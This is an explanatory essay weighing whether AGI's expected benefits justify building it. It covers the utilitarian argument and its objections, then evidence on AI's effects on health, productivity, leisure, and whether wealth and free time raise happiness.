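# Whether building artificial general intelligence can be justified by its expected benefit to humanity

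## The argument from expected benefit, step by step

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people can. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are all working towards AGI, and their leaders defend the work with broadly the same argument, that the risks are serious but humanity can expect to gain more than it stands to lose. This argument from expected benefit has more parts than its defenders usually spell out, and a person can accept some of them while rejecting others.

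### What AGI is, and who argues for building it

Definitions of AGI vary. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has described a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) criticises this wording because it seems to leave out physical tasks such as locomotion. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and tests for it with the kinds of cognitive tests psychologists give people.

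Whether AGI already exists depends partly on which of these standards one picks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) concludes that the systems researchers evaluated in 2025 fall short of the well-educated-adult standard, because they had great knowledge but also serious gaps, for example in storing long-term memories. Those systems are now old. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that progress had sped up drastically since the summer, mainly because AI now helps to build its own successors. In November he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI was surpassing human capabilities "in domain after domain". Hassabis thought in July that AGI was probably only a few years off, according to Exame's *Abundância ou catástrofe?* (2026).

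Superintelligence, a stage beyond AGI, is AI that far exceeds the best humans in practically every intellectual field. This definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) listed an end to ageing and disease among the things a superintelligence would probably make possible. The larger benefits people promise from AGI tend to be of this sort, so the case for AGI often depends on the superintelligence that is supposed to follow it.

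OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) put the argument most plainly, saying that "because the upside of AGI is so great", the company did not think it possible or desirable for society to stop development forever. The same document promises to treat the risks as existential, meaning they could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of comparable gravity. In *Our principles*, which sets out the company's current principles, OpenAI's chief executive Altman (2026) expects AI to be "hugely beneficial on the whole" and to help people be "happier and more fulfilled". heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* notes that the company's emphasis has shifted since its charter from long-term safety towards prosperity.

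Amodei argues that not building the technology "deprives humanity of benefits" or leaves it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast is reckless. He calls a halt both infeasible and undesirable. Only the claim that it is undesirable belongs to the argument from benefit, because AGI could be impossible to stop whether or not it was good for humanity. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

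The most explicit philosophical treatment is Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which likens humanity to a patient with a fatal heart condition who is deciding whether to risk surgery. Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist. When readers questioned this in a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, he replied that he would not argue it was the correct stance.

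### Utilitarianism, aggregation and expected value

Utilitarianism is the moral theory closest to this way of reasoning. It holds that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total welfare, counting everyone's equally. Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick gave it its classic form in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. *Types of Utilitarianism*, a chapter of an online textbook that Chappell co-wrote, divides the theory into four claims. The first, consequentialism, is that only the value of outcomes ultimately matters. The second is that only welfare makes an outcome good or bad. The third is that a given amount of welfare counts the same whoever enjoys it, and the fourth is that the value of an outcome is the sum of the welfare in it. Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself, even when it hurts nobody, accepts the first claim but rejects the second.

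Utilitarians disagree about whether welfare consists of happiness, meaning the balance of pleasure over pain, as the classical utilitarians held, or of getting what one wants, as preference utilitarians hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* describes the usual test case, Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives its user a lifetime of convincing and delightful illusions, including friends who do not exist and medals nobody awarded. Refusing to enter seems irrational if only happiness counts, but if preferences count, a person who wants real friends has good reason to stay out. The preference view also faces problems, because people sometimes want things out of ignorance or depression, and it is hard to compare the strength of different people's wishes. Altman's principles promise both greater happiness and the chance for people to "pursue their dreams",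 but a future with advanced AI could provide a good deal of one and much less of the other.

Adding up gains and losses across different people is called aggregation. It allows many small gains to outweigh one person's large loss. A utilitarian holds that preventing enough mild headaches, perhaps an enormous number, would be worth more than saving a life. Many people find that hard to accept, though *Types of Utilitarianism* points out that most of us accept ordinary speed limits even though much lower ones would save lives, because slow driving would inconvenience so many people. The slogan "the greatest happiness for the greatest number" describes aggregation slightly inaccurately, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, because an act can make most people happier and still fail the utilitarian test if the minority loses much more than the majority gains. So the claim that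 AGI would make *most* people better off is not yet a utilitarian argument for building it, because it leaves out the size of the losses.

Nobody knows in advance how AGI will turn out, so the argument is based on expected value. The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives has an expected value of 100 lives, while a 50% chance of saving 150 has an expected value of 75. A utilitarian who goes by expected value prefers the 10% chance, even though it will probably save nobody.

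Some utilitarians instead judge acts by their actual results. *Types of Utilitarianism* gives the example of a doctor who treats a chronic runny nose with a drug that cures one patient in a hundred and kills the rest. The patient happens to recover, so the doctor did the right thing judged by the result, even though the odds made the treatment reckless. The argument for AGI has to rely on the odds because we don't yet know the results. A good outcome would therefore not prove that the builders were right, just as the patient's recovery doesn't vindicate the doctor.

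A standard of rightness is different from a method of deciding. Most utilitarians hold that total welfare determines whether an act is right or wrong, but they usually advise people against calculating it before they act, because people miscalculate. Similarly, an investor whose only aim is a high return may do best to buy an index fund and stop picking shares. A utilitarian could therefore think that building AGI is right only if it maximises expected welfare, and also think that a company with a stake in the answer should not settle the question by its own calculation.

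### The five steps

With these terms in hand, the argument runs as follows.

1. AGI would greatly improve health, productivity and leisure.
2. These gains would raise people's welfare.
3. Weighted by probability, the gains exceed the harms.
4. Building AGI does better, in expected value, than every available alternative.
5. An act with the best expected outcome is morally permissible.

Therefore it is permissible to build AGI.

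Steps 1 to 4 largely involve estimating facts and values. Medicine and economics are relevant to step 1. Step 2 requires a view of what welfare is and evidence on whether money and free time produce it. Either of these two steps could fail without the other. For example, a country might grow far richer without its people becoming happier.

Step 3 requires probabilities. Amodei thinks it is fundamentally wrong to picture the building of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, since the chance depends on how carefully developers train, test and hold back their systems. He is right that "building AGI" names many different acts, with different risks. Whoever defends step 3 still needs a number, and so must say which way of building AGI they have in mind and how likely the builders are to stick to it. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing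 the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts rather than argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

Step 4 differs from step 3 because an act can do more good than harm and still be worse than an available alternative. The relevant measure is expected net benefit, which is the expected value of building AGI minus the expected value of the alternative. Bostrom is right that the alternative is not safe, since without superintelligence people will keep dying of disease and age, and other dangers will remain. But companies could also improve their models more slowly, as Amodei himself now wants, instead of racing ahead or stopping.

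### A toy calculation

Suppose that building AGI has three possible outcomes, each scored in units of welfare relative to a world that never builds it. The scores, which are invented, are 100 for a large benefit, 0 for little change, and −1,000 for a catastrophe.

| Outcome | Value | Chance (optimist) | Value × chance | Chance (pessimist) | Value × chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large benefit | +100 | 60% | +60 | 60% | +60 |
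| Little change | 0 | 35% | 0 | 30% | 0 |
| Catastrophe | −1,000 | 5% | −50 | 10% | −100 |
| **Expected value** | | | **+10** | | **−40** |

The optimist and the pessimist agree on how good the benefit would be, how bad the catastrophe would be, and how likely the benefit is. The pessimist rates catastrophe five percentage points more likely and "little change", which has a value of zero, five points less likely. This difference reverses the conclusion. With the chance of a large benefit held at 60%, not building has the higher expected value if the risk of catastrophe is above 6%.

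The values assigned to the outcomes matter as much as the probabilities. Someone who puts the loss at 500 instead of 1,000 gets an expected benefit of +10 even with the pessimist's odds. The size of the loss from a catastrophe depends heavily on whether one counts only the people alive today or also the generations who would never be born, so two people could agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about whether the expected benefit is positive.

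Suppose there is also a slower project, whose large benefit would come later and so be worth only 80, but whose extra care would cut the risk of catastrophe to 2%. Its expected value would be 60% of 80 minus 2% of 1,000, or +28. Even on the optimist's figures, then, building AGI fast is better than not building it (+10) but worse than building it slowly, so step 3 holds for the fast project but step 4 fails.

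### The moral principle in step 5

No forecast could establish step 5, and it can fail even if steps 1 to 4 hold. It is weaker than utilitarianism, because it implies only that building AGI would be allowed if those four steps were true. Utilitarianism, in its usual maximising form, implies that the best act is the only right one, so in that case it would be *wrong* not to build AGI.

Even so, many people reject it, and the standard objection is a case called Transplant. Five hospital patients will die unless each receives an organ. A sixth person, in for routine tests, is a match for all five. A surgeon could save them by killing this person and using the organs. If we stipulate that nobody will ever find out, the killing has the best expected outcome, yet most people find it abominable.

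Some utilitarians accept the result and say that our reactions evolved for normal situations and are no guide to such a contrived one. Others adjust their account of value so that a killing is worse than other deaths. That adjustment fails if the five patients are victims of attempted murder. There will then be five killings if the surgeon does nothing and one if the surgeon operates, yet most people still think the surgeon must not operate. Utilitarians can adjust the theory again to let the surgeon give special weight to killings the surgeon commits, but this moves it some way from the idea that the best outcome, seen impartially, settles what anyone may do.

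Transplant is very different from AGI because the person in the sixth bed is certain to die and gains nothing, whereas the people AGI would put at risk might also live longer because of it. The case still weakens step 5 as a general rule, so anyone who applies the rule to AGI has to explain why AGI is not another exception. Contractualists, who ask whether any individual could reasonably reject the principle behind an act, will want that explanation addressed to each person at risk.

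The companies' own statements rarely mention such a principle. Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, argued that it is there all the same. To want AI to be "beneficial", she wrote, already implies a commitment to consequentialism, and anyone who believes that a beneficial AI is therefore an ethical one has taken benefit to mean the greatest good for the greatest number. The word also hides choices that utilitarians have had to argue about in the open, such as who counts, which goods count, and how to rank them when they conflict. (Roff makes a separate claim about reinforcement learning, the technique of training a system by reward. She thinks that a system trained this way reasons like a crude utilitarian, which is a point about how AI behaves and not about whether to build it.)

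Roff's point goes too far as a claim about the word "beneficial" alone. A doctor who wants treatments to be beneficial may still refuse to operate on someone who has not agreed. OpenAI's charter promises to avoid concentrating power unduly, and Altman wants key decisions about AI to go through democratic processes. Either commitment could be a limit on the pursuit of benefit or just a means to more of it. Roff's point is stronger against people who defend the risk only by citing the benefits, because they do need something like step 5. The phrase "benefits all of humanity" in OpenAI's mission statement can mean that each person gains, or that the total goes up while some people lose. The calculation above measures only the total.

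## What AGI could do for health, productivity and leisure

The argument for building AGI starts with the claim that it would greatly improve health, productivity and leisure. The evidence for these three benefits is uneven. AI has already helped produce a drug that has reached the last round of trials before approval, but its effect on whole economies is still small, and there is little sign that it has shortened the working week.

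### Health

*Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024) makes the best-known forecast, that within 5 to 10 years of being built, "powerful AI" would bring about progress in biology and medicine that would otherwise take 50 to 100 years. Amodei dislikes the term AGI, and by "powerful AI" he means something somewhat stronger: a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

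Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of the progress in biology, and that most of these discoveries are tools for measuring living things or changing them, such as genome sequencing or the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He thinks a shortage of talent holds these discoveries back more than a shortage of money. The same few people tend to make them, often on small budgets and often years after they became possible. Biologists had known about the bacterial defence behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. Amodei guesses that such discoveries would come at least ten times as fast if AI systems did nearly everything that biologists do, including designing experiments and directing the people or robots who carry them out.

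He doesn't expect a hundredfold speed-up. Cells take time to grow, animal experiments take months, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Each project therefore has a minimum length that greater intelligence can't reduce, although many projects can run at once. This is why he is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in a decade but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year.

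Amodei thinks AI would probably make it possible to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, cure most mental illness, eliminate most cancer and extend the human lifespan to about 150 years. He calls these guesses, and some of them go further than the trends he cites. Death rates from cancer have been falling by about 2% a year, and he infers that medicine would eliminate most cancer this century even without AI. At that pace the rate would fall by 87% in a century, and the 95% reduction he thinks possible would take nearly 150 years. The lifespan figure has weaker support. Life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to about 75, so he describes a second doubling as "on trend". But he acknowledges that the first doubling came mostly from preventing early deaths, many of them in childhood, whereas the second would require slowing ageing itself.

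AI can already do some of this virtual biologist's work. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* describes how José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, and his team spent nearly a decade finding out how certain bacteria pass on their resistance to antibiotics. In 2024, before the team had published its answer, Penadés described the problem to an AI agent called Co-Scientist. Within two days it returned five possible explanations, with the team's own ranked first. Comparing two days with a decade overstates the AI's advantage a little, because much of the decade went into proving the hypothesis, and a lab that did not already know the answer would still have had to prove it.

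The same division of labour applies in drug development. Rentosertib treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used one AI program to identify the protein that the drug acts on and another to design the molecule. Insilico Medicine (2026) reported that over 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98.4 millilitres in forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath, while patients on a placebo lost 20.3 millilitres. The trial had only 71 patients, split between three dosing schedules and a placebo, and Particle.news' *AI-Designed Rentosertib Improves Lung Function in Phase IIa IPF Trial* notes that several of them suffered liver injury. The investigators, quoted in AJMC's *AI derived therapy for IPF shows potential in phase 2a trial*, want longer trials in larger and more varied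 groups.

In July 2026, Insilico Medicine announced the start of a phase III trial of rentosertib, its AI-designed drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. The trial will follow about 320 patients for 52 weeks, according to PharmaShots' *Insilico Medicine Advances AI-Designed IPF Drug Rentosertib into P-III Trial*. AI sped up the search for the molecule but cannot shorten the year that each patient has to spend taking it.

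Suppose a drug takes four years to find and six to test (these numbers are invented). If AI found it instantly, the process would still take six years instead of ten, which is less than twice as fast. Amodei has two answers. The first is that trials are slow mainly because most new drugs barely work. Statistics supports this, because the number of patients a trial needs is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the drug's effect, so a drug with three times the effect needs about a ninth as many patients. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against Covid, for example, in nine months. His second answer is that a delay of a year or so per drug matters little if hundreds of drugs go through trials at the same time.

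Both answers have limits. A short, small trial of a powerful drug can prove that it works and still miss side effects that are rare or slow to appear. Hundreds of simultaneous trials need hundreds of times the volunteers, doctors and clinics. Drugs against ageing are the hardest to test, because a trial that measures lifespan takes decades. Amodei hopes that scientists will find biological markers of ageing reliable enough to measure instead. *Claude accelerates protein design*, a post by his company, Anthropic, attributes many of the delays in drug development to "policy and operational bottlenecks". When Anthropic published the post, it was blocking life-science research in its most capable model, so scientists could not yet use that model for this work.

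After approval, a treatment still has to reach people. Amodei guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits could spread to even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. Vaccination campaigns eradicated smallpox, and a one-dose malaria vaccine would be far easier to distribute than drugs that people need every time they fall ill. But he is less confident about distributing cures than about inventing them, because intelligence is less able to fix corruption, weak institutions and distrust of medicine.

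### Productivity

Economists usually measure productivity as output per hour of work. AGI could raise it by replacing labour. In an ordinary economy, each extra machine adds less than the last because the number of people available to use the machines is limited. If AI and robots can do the work themselves, a country can invest what they produce in building more of them, and population growth no longer limits economic growth.

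AGI could also speed up research. Better technology is the main source of long-run growth, and income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, even though ideas seem to be getting harder to find. Copying an AI researcher is much cheaper than training a human one. A one-time increase in research effort would raise growth only until new ideas became harder to find. Research effort would have to keep expanding to keep growth high, which it could do if some of the extra output went towards buying more chips.

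These mechanisms could in theory produce growth far outside modern experience. At 2% a year, income doubles in 35 years. Amodei's "dream scenario" for developing countries is 20% a year, which would double income in under four years. He calculates that this would bring sub-Saharan Africa, where output per person is now about $2,000, to China's present level in 5 to 10 years. Ten years is about right, but five is much too short, since output per person would by then have reached only about $5,000. The best precedent he cites is the 10% growth that several East Asian economies sustained in the late twentieth century, and he presents 20% as a goal to work for, not as what will happen by default.

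Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) uses a more explicit economic model to estimate how much more research AI would make possible. The study, led by Johannes Hermle, Benjamin Jones and Lukas Althoff, classified some 207,000 research sessions and surveyed 528 researchers. A Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), gives the results for statistics and computer science. With AI's present abilities, research output in those fields would roughly double. If AI automated every stage that does not involve physical work, output would rise by as much as 15 or 16 times. The study presents these results as scenarios that depend on its assumptions, and they concern research output, which is very different from national income. Statistics and computer science are also unusually favourable cases because they need little laboratory work.

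A simpler calculation shows why the two figures can be so far apart. If a project's steps must happen one after another, and AI reduces a share *s* of the total time to nothing, the project goes 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast. That is twice as fast when *s* is 50%, ten times as fast at 90%, and almost 17 times as fast at 94%. Most of the gain comes from the last few steps to be automated, so the speedup depends heavily on whether AI can do them.

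For now the remaining steps are mostly physical. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combined a survey of scientists with data on how people use Google's AI. On average, the scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. In a 45-hour week that is about a sixth more research time, a valuable gain but far short of Amodei's tenfold speedup. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44% of the 637 respondents said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments, and 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Hall adds that the researchers recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI.

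Checking AI's output also reduces the time it saves. Among scientists who save time with AI, 46% spend more than a quarter of the saved time on checking. This is harder in some fields than in others. Mathematicians can check a proof against formal rules, and AI has advanced quickly in mathematics. To check a prediction about a protein, someone has to make the protein and test it in a living system. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who has built virtual laboratories run by AI, told Hall that only a limited range of real experiments can be automated so far, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

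More research does not guarantee more progress. AI Snake Oil's *Could AI slow science?* points out that the number of papers published each year grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, by the available measures, stayed constant or slowed. Persuasion's *The Real Reason Science Is Broken* describes a study of 41 million papers that gives this concern some support. Scientists who used AI published three times as many papers, but the range of topics under study shrank by nearly 5%. AI may not have caused all the extra papers, since ambitious scientists may be quicker to adopt it. Even so, counting papers will probably overestimate the benefit of AI.

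Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish inventing a method from building products with it, and both from the slow process by which people and organisations learn to use those products well. Factories had electricity for decades before it did much for their productivity, because owners first had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy too, because the pace is limited by how fast institutions adapt, even if models become more capable.

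Unlike an electric motor, which could not redesign the factory, an AI that learns a job as a new employee does and reorganises the office around itself might need much less adaptation from everyone else. This argument is good for work that people do at a computer, but weaker for hospitals and courts, where the law often requires a human to approve decisions, and for building sites, where much of the work is physical.

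Surveys and pay records so far fit the slower picture. In a survey reported by the FRED Blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, the share of American workers who had used generative AI for work in the past week rose quickly, from 28% in the third quarter of 2024 to 39% in the second quarter of 2026. But the share of all work hours saved rose only from 1.6% to 2.2%, which is about 53 minutes in a 40-hour week. Even if every saved hour went into equally useful work, the increase would have added only about a third of a percentage point a year to output.

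People who use AI heavily report much larger savings. The Los Angeles Times' *AI is cutting hours of office work* (2026) covers a survey of 6,000 digital workers by an institute sponsored by an AI company. The workers said AI saved them roughly 11 hours a week, but they spent more than six hours checking and correcting its work. If the 11 hours do not already account for that time, it cancels more than half of the saving.

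Businesses see less of the gain than their employees do. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people, found that 80% thought AI had made them more productive, while 37% said it had added anything to their organisation's operating profit. The second figure had hardly changed in a year. But profit is an imperfect measure of what humanity gains. If competition forces firms to pass their savings on as lower prices, customers benefit while profits stay the same.

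The best evidence on pay and hours comes from Denmark, because it does not depend on workers' own impressions of either. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations with high exposure to AI to monthly administrative records, and compared how earnings and hours changed for people who took up chatbots and people who did not. Two years after the launch of ChatGPT, it found no effect on either and could rule out effects larger than 2%. An earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), suggests a reason: the average time saving was just 3%, and little of it reached workers' pay. The study is strong evidence about early chatbots, but its records stop in December 2024, before AI agents could take over long pieces of work, so it is weak evidence about the AI of late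 2026.

### Leisure

If people can produce more in an hour, they can work fewer hours without becoming poorer. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that living standards in the advanced countries would be four to eight times as high within a century, and that people would then need to work only about 15 hours a week. The full-time week in industrial countries had already fallen from around 60 hours in 1870 to under 50 by the time he wrote, and he expected the trend to continue.

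Keynes's 1930 forecast for the next hundred years was broadly right about output but wrong about working hours. With a few years left, output per person in Britain and the United States has grown about as much as he expected, but a full-time job still takes around 40 hours a week. People took most of the gain as goods and services rather than free time. A worker who produces six times as much per hour as in 1930 could cut a 48-hour week to 15 hours and still produce nearly twice as much as before. By working 40 hours, the same worker produces five times as much.

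One reason is that a higher wage makes free time easier to afford but also means giving up more pay for each hour off. Another is that wants grow with income. Keynes noticed that some needs have a limit, but the desire to be better off than other people may have none. Many employers also offer only full-time jobs, so working hours depend a good deal on custom and law. Germans work several hundred fewer hours a year than Americans on average, partly because more of them work part-time, although they produce nearly as much per hour.

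People with full-time jobs did gain leisure in other ways. They start work later in life than their great-grandparents did, have longer holidays and spend more years in retirement, and machines now do some of their housework. So growth has given people some free time, though far less than it could have.

AI has so far followed the same pattern. The scientists whom Codreanu and colleagues surveyed put most of their saved hours into more research. Most of the Danish workers used the time for other tasks instead of rest, according to Workplace Insight's *Meh. Generative AI in the workplace is delivering modest returns*. RFBerlin's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* reports that AI has also created new tasks, such as reviewing its output, for one in five users in workplaces that encourage its use.

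AGI could break this pattern, because free time would no longer depend on workers choosing it. As long as AI can do only 90% of a job, Amodei expects the remaining 10% to keep almost everyone employed and make them more productive. In the long run, he thinks AI will become too capable and cheap for this to hold. Most people might then have as much free time as they wanted but no wage, so they would need another source of income, such as shares in the companies or payments from the state. Amodei suggests that a universal basic income might be a small part of the answer and admits that nobody has yet worked out the rest. Without a replacement for wages, AGI would bring unemployment rather than leisure. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had already fallen by about 11% between November 2022 and June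 2026, though other causes may have contributed.

### What would take AGI

Some of the promised benefits do not depend on AGI. AI systems that fall short of it have proposed good hypotheses, helped to design a drug that improved patients' breathing in a small trial, and saved scientists most of a working day each week. They will probably continue to provide such benefits even if progress towards AGI stops, which matters when comparing AGI with narrower AI.

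The largest promises, including a life in which nobody has to work, would by contrast need AI that can replace people and not just assist them. Amodei's compressed century requires AI to take over nearly all of biological research, because any steps left to people would limit the pace. Growth of 20% a year would need something similar across the economy. Much of that work would also need robots, because a system could meet the usual definitions of AGI without being able to lay a brick. Nobody has yet observed any of this, so the case for it rests on theory.

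The small effects researchers have measured don't refute that theory. If gains arrive mostly when AI takes over the last steps of a job, they should look modest for a long time and then grow quickly. But Narayanan and Kapoor would also expect modest gains now, so the present figures are weak evidence for either view. The limits on trials and distribution are more informative, because they would still exist when AGI arrived. They make it quite possible that Amodei is right about what AGI could eventually do for health but wrong about the ten-year timeline. In that case, someone who is 75 could die before the cures arrive, though the delay might hardly matter for a child born today.

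## Whether more wealth and free time would make people happier

Money and leisure support the case for AGI only if they raise people's welfare. This second step of the argument is weaker than most people would expect. Richer people are happier on average, but not by much, and experiments that gave people money have had mixed results.

### Two ways to measure happiness

Psychologists measure happiness by asking people about it. Some questions are about feelings, such as how good someone feels right now or how often they felt unhappy in the past two weeks. Others ask people to judge their life as a whole. In one common version, people imagine a ladder whose top step, numbered 10, is the best possible life for them, and say which step they are on.

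The two kinds of answer can differ. A woman with a new baby might be tired and irritable for most of the day and still put her life on step 9. A classical utilitarian, who counts only pleasure and pain, should care more about people's feelings. A preference utilitarian would find the life rating more useful, because it reflects whether people are getting what they want.

### Whether growth makes countries happier

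The best-known reason to doubt that more wealth would make people happier is the Easterlin paradox. *The Easterlin Paradox* (Easterlin and O'Connor, 2025) explains that at any one time, richer people and countries are happier than poorer ones, but happiness does not trend upwards as incomes grow. Richard Easterlin, the first economist to study happiness data, pointed this out in 1974, using figures over time for the United States.

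There are two common explanations for why more wealth might not make people happier. If people judge their income by what others earn, a rise that everyone gets leaves them feeling no richer. And if people get used to what they have, the pleasure of a rise wears off. *Income and Well-Being*, a paper that separates absolute income from income relative to other people's, links both to less negative emotion, but links only relative income to more positive emotion. This matters for AGI because its defenders promise growth for everyone, which can't raise everyone's income relative to other people's.

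Some economists reject the Easterlin paradox. Daniel Sacks, Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers argued that life satisfaction does tend to rise as countries' economies grow (Reason, 2013). Newer data support Easterlin's view, at least for rich countries. An analysis described by Economics Observatory found no significant correlation between growth in income and in happiness from 2009 to 2019, though ten years is a short period for testing a claim about long-run trends.

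Survey scores may also stay flat even if people become happier. A scale that stops at 10 leaves little room for scores to rise, and people may raise their standards as life improves, so that a 7 today describes a better life than a 7 did in 1974. But anyone who defends AGI with this argument can no longer cite the surveys as evidence that growth makes people happier.

Utilitarians also reply that small gains add up. Founders Pledge's *Does Economic Growth Meaningfully Improve Well-being?* applies Easterlin's own low estimate to a hypothetical country with Ethiopia's population that grows one percentage point faster for 40 years. Summed over everyone who lives there, the gain in happiness is very large. This is a good argument for ordinary growth policies, which carry little risk. It is a weaker argument for building AGI, because a catastrophe would affect everyone too, so multiplying by the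 population increases the loss as well as the gain.

### Richer and poorer people

In 2010 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that Americans' day-to-day happiness stopped rising at an income of about $75,000 a year. Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income*, found that happiness kept rising, just as steeply above $80,000 as below. Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed Killingsworth's data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers mediating. The data came from 33,391 employed American adults, who had answered phone prompts about how they felt at that moment, typically three times a day for several weeks.

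Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023), in *Income and emotional well-being*, concluded that each side was partly right. Average happiness rises steadily with the logarithm of income. But among the least happy 15 to 20% of people, it levels off at around $100,000, perhaps because more money does not relieve heartbreak, bereavement or clinical depression. Among the happiest 30%, it rises faster above that income than below it.

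The levelling off may not be real. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, objects that the three researchers took the $100,000 threshold from the earlier study instead of estimating it. When he reanalysed the data without assuming a threshold, a straight line fitted about as well as a curve. His criticism does not affect the average pattern.

A logarithmic relation means that each doubling of income adds the same amount of happiness. Going from $15,000 to $30,000 adds as much happiness as going from $150,000 to $300,000, although the second rise costs ten times as much. In Killingsworth's data, median happiness differed by only about five points on a 100-point scale between household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000. That income range spans about four doublings, so each doubling goes with about 1.2 points, and a tenfold rise, which is about 3.3 doublings, goes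 with about four points.

Other things affect how people feel more than income does. In the data Kahneman and Deaton used, a fourfold difference in income had less than a third of the effect of a headache on how people had felt the day before.

All these figures compare different people, so they do not show how money affects happiness. Cheerfulness may help people earn more, and illness can make people both poor and unhappy.

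### What happens when people are given money

Lotteries come closer to an answer because they hand out money at random. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, surveyed 3,362 Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after the draw. They compared only players who had the same chances of winning but won different amounts, or nothing. Each $100,000 of after-tax winnings raised life satisfaction by 0.037 standard deviations, which is about 0.07 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The gain showed no sign of fading.

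The estimated effects on happiness and mental health were less than half as large and were not statistically distinguishable from zero. So the winners judged their lives to be somewhat better, but did not clearly feel better from day to day. A preference utilitarian would see more benefit in this result than a classical utilitarian would. Even the gain in satisfaction may partly reflect the pleasure of being richer than the neighbours, which AGI could not give to everybody.

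OpenResearch ran an experiment closer to the basic income often proposed for a world without jobs. For three years, 1,000 low-income Americans aged 21 to 40 received $1,000 a month with no conditions, while a control group of 2,000 received $50. The larger payment was about 40% of the average recipient's household income before the trial. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that recipients worked one to two hours less a week and spent most of the time they gained on leisure. Their wellbeing rose on every measure in the first year. By the second year the gain was no longer statistically significant, and by the end the estimates were slightly negative, but not significantly.

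*Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports that stress followed the same course and that the money did not improve physical health. Recipients may have got used to the money. Vivalt considers this a strong candidate explanation in *Escaping hedonic adaptation is hard*, a forum post about the results, but she lists others. Incomes rose in both groups during the trial, so the payments became a smaller share of recipients' income. Some recipients may have been disappointed that the money did not change their lives more, and the first year overlapped with the worst of the pandemic. She adds that nobody turned the money down, which matters to a preference utilitarian.

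A German trial had much better results. *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) compared 107 people who received €1,200 a month for three years with 1,580 who received no such payments. Life satisfaction rose by 0.43 standard deviations, mental health by 0.31 and a sense of purpose by 0.25. In a March 2026 update, about 90% of the overall gain remained, on average, 6 and 18 months after the payments stopped.

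Differences in the recipients' circumstances may explain why two similar payments had such different effects. Bohmann and colleagues point out that everyone in their trial lived alone at the start and could decide how to spend the whole sum, whereas the American households averaged three members. Germany also has nearly universal health insurance and a stronger safety net. The German group is small, and people in the control group knew what they had missed, which could have lowered their scores. The researchers checked for this and think it unlikely to explain the result.

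Other American trials have also had mixed results. In *How effective is more money*, Jaroszewicz, Hauser and colleagues gave people in poverty a single payment of $500 or $2,000 and found no improvement in their wellbeing over the next 15 weeks, although experts had predicted one. But *Improvements in stress and sleep following 24-months of Guaranteed Income* (2026), a trial among Black women in Georgia, found that recipients still slept better and felt less distress after two years. Money can evidently make a lasting difference, at least to poor people in the right conditions. None of the trials tested what would happen if everyone became richer at once.

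### Free time and lost jobs

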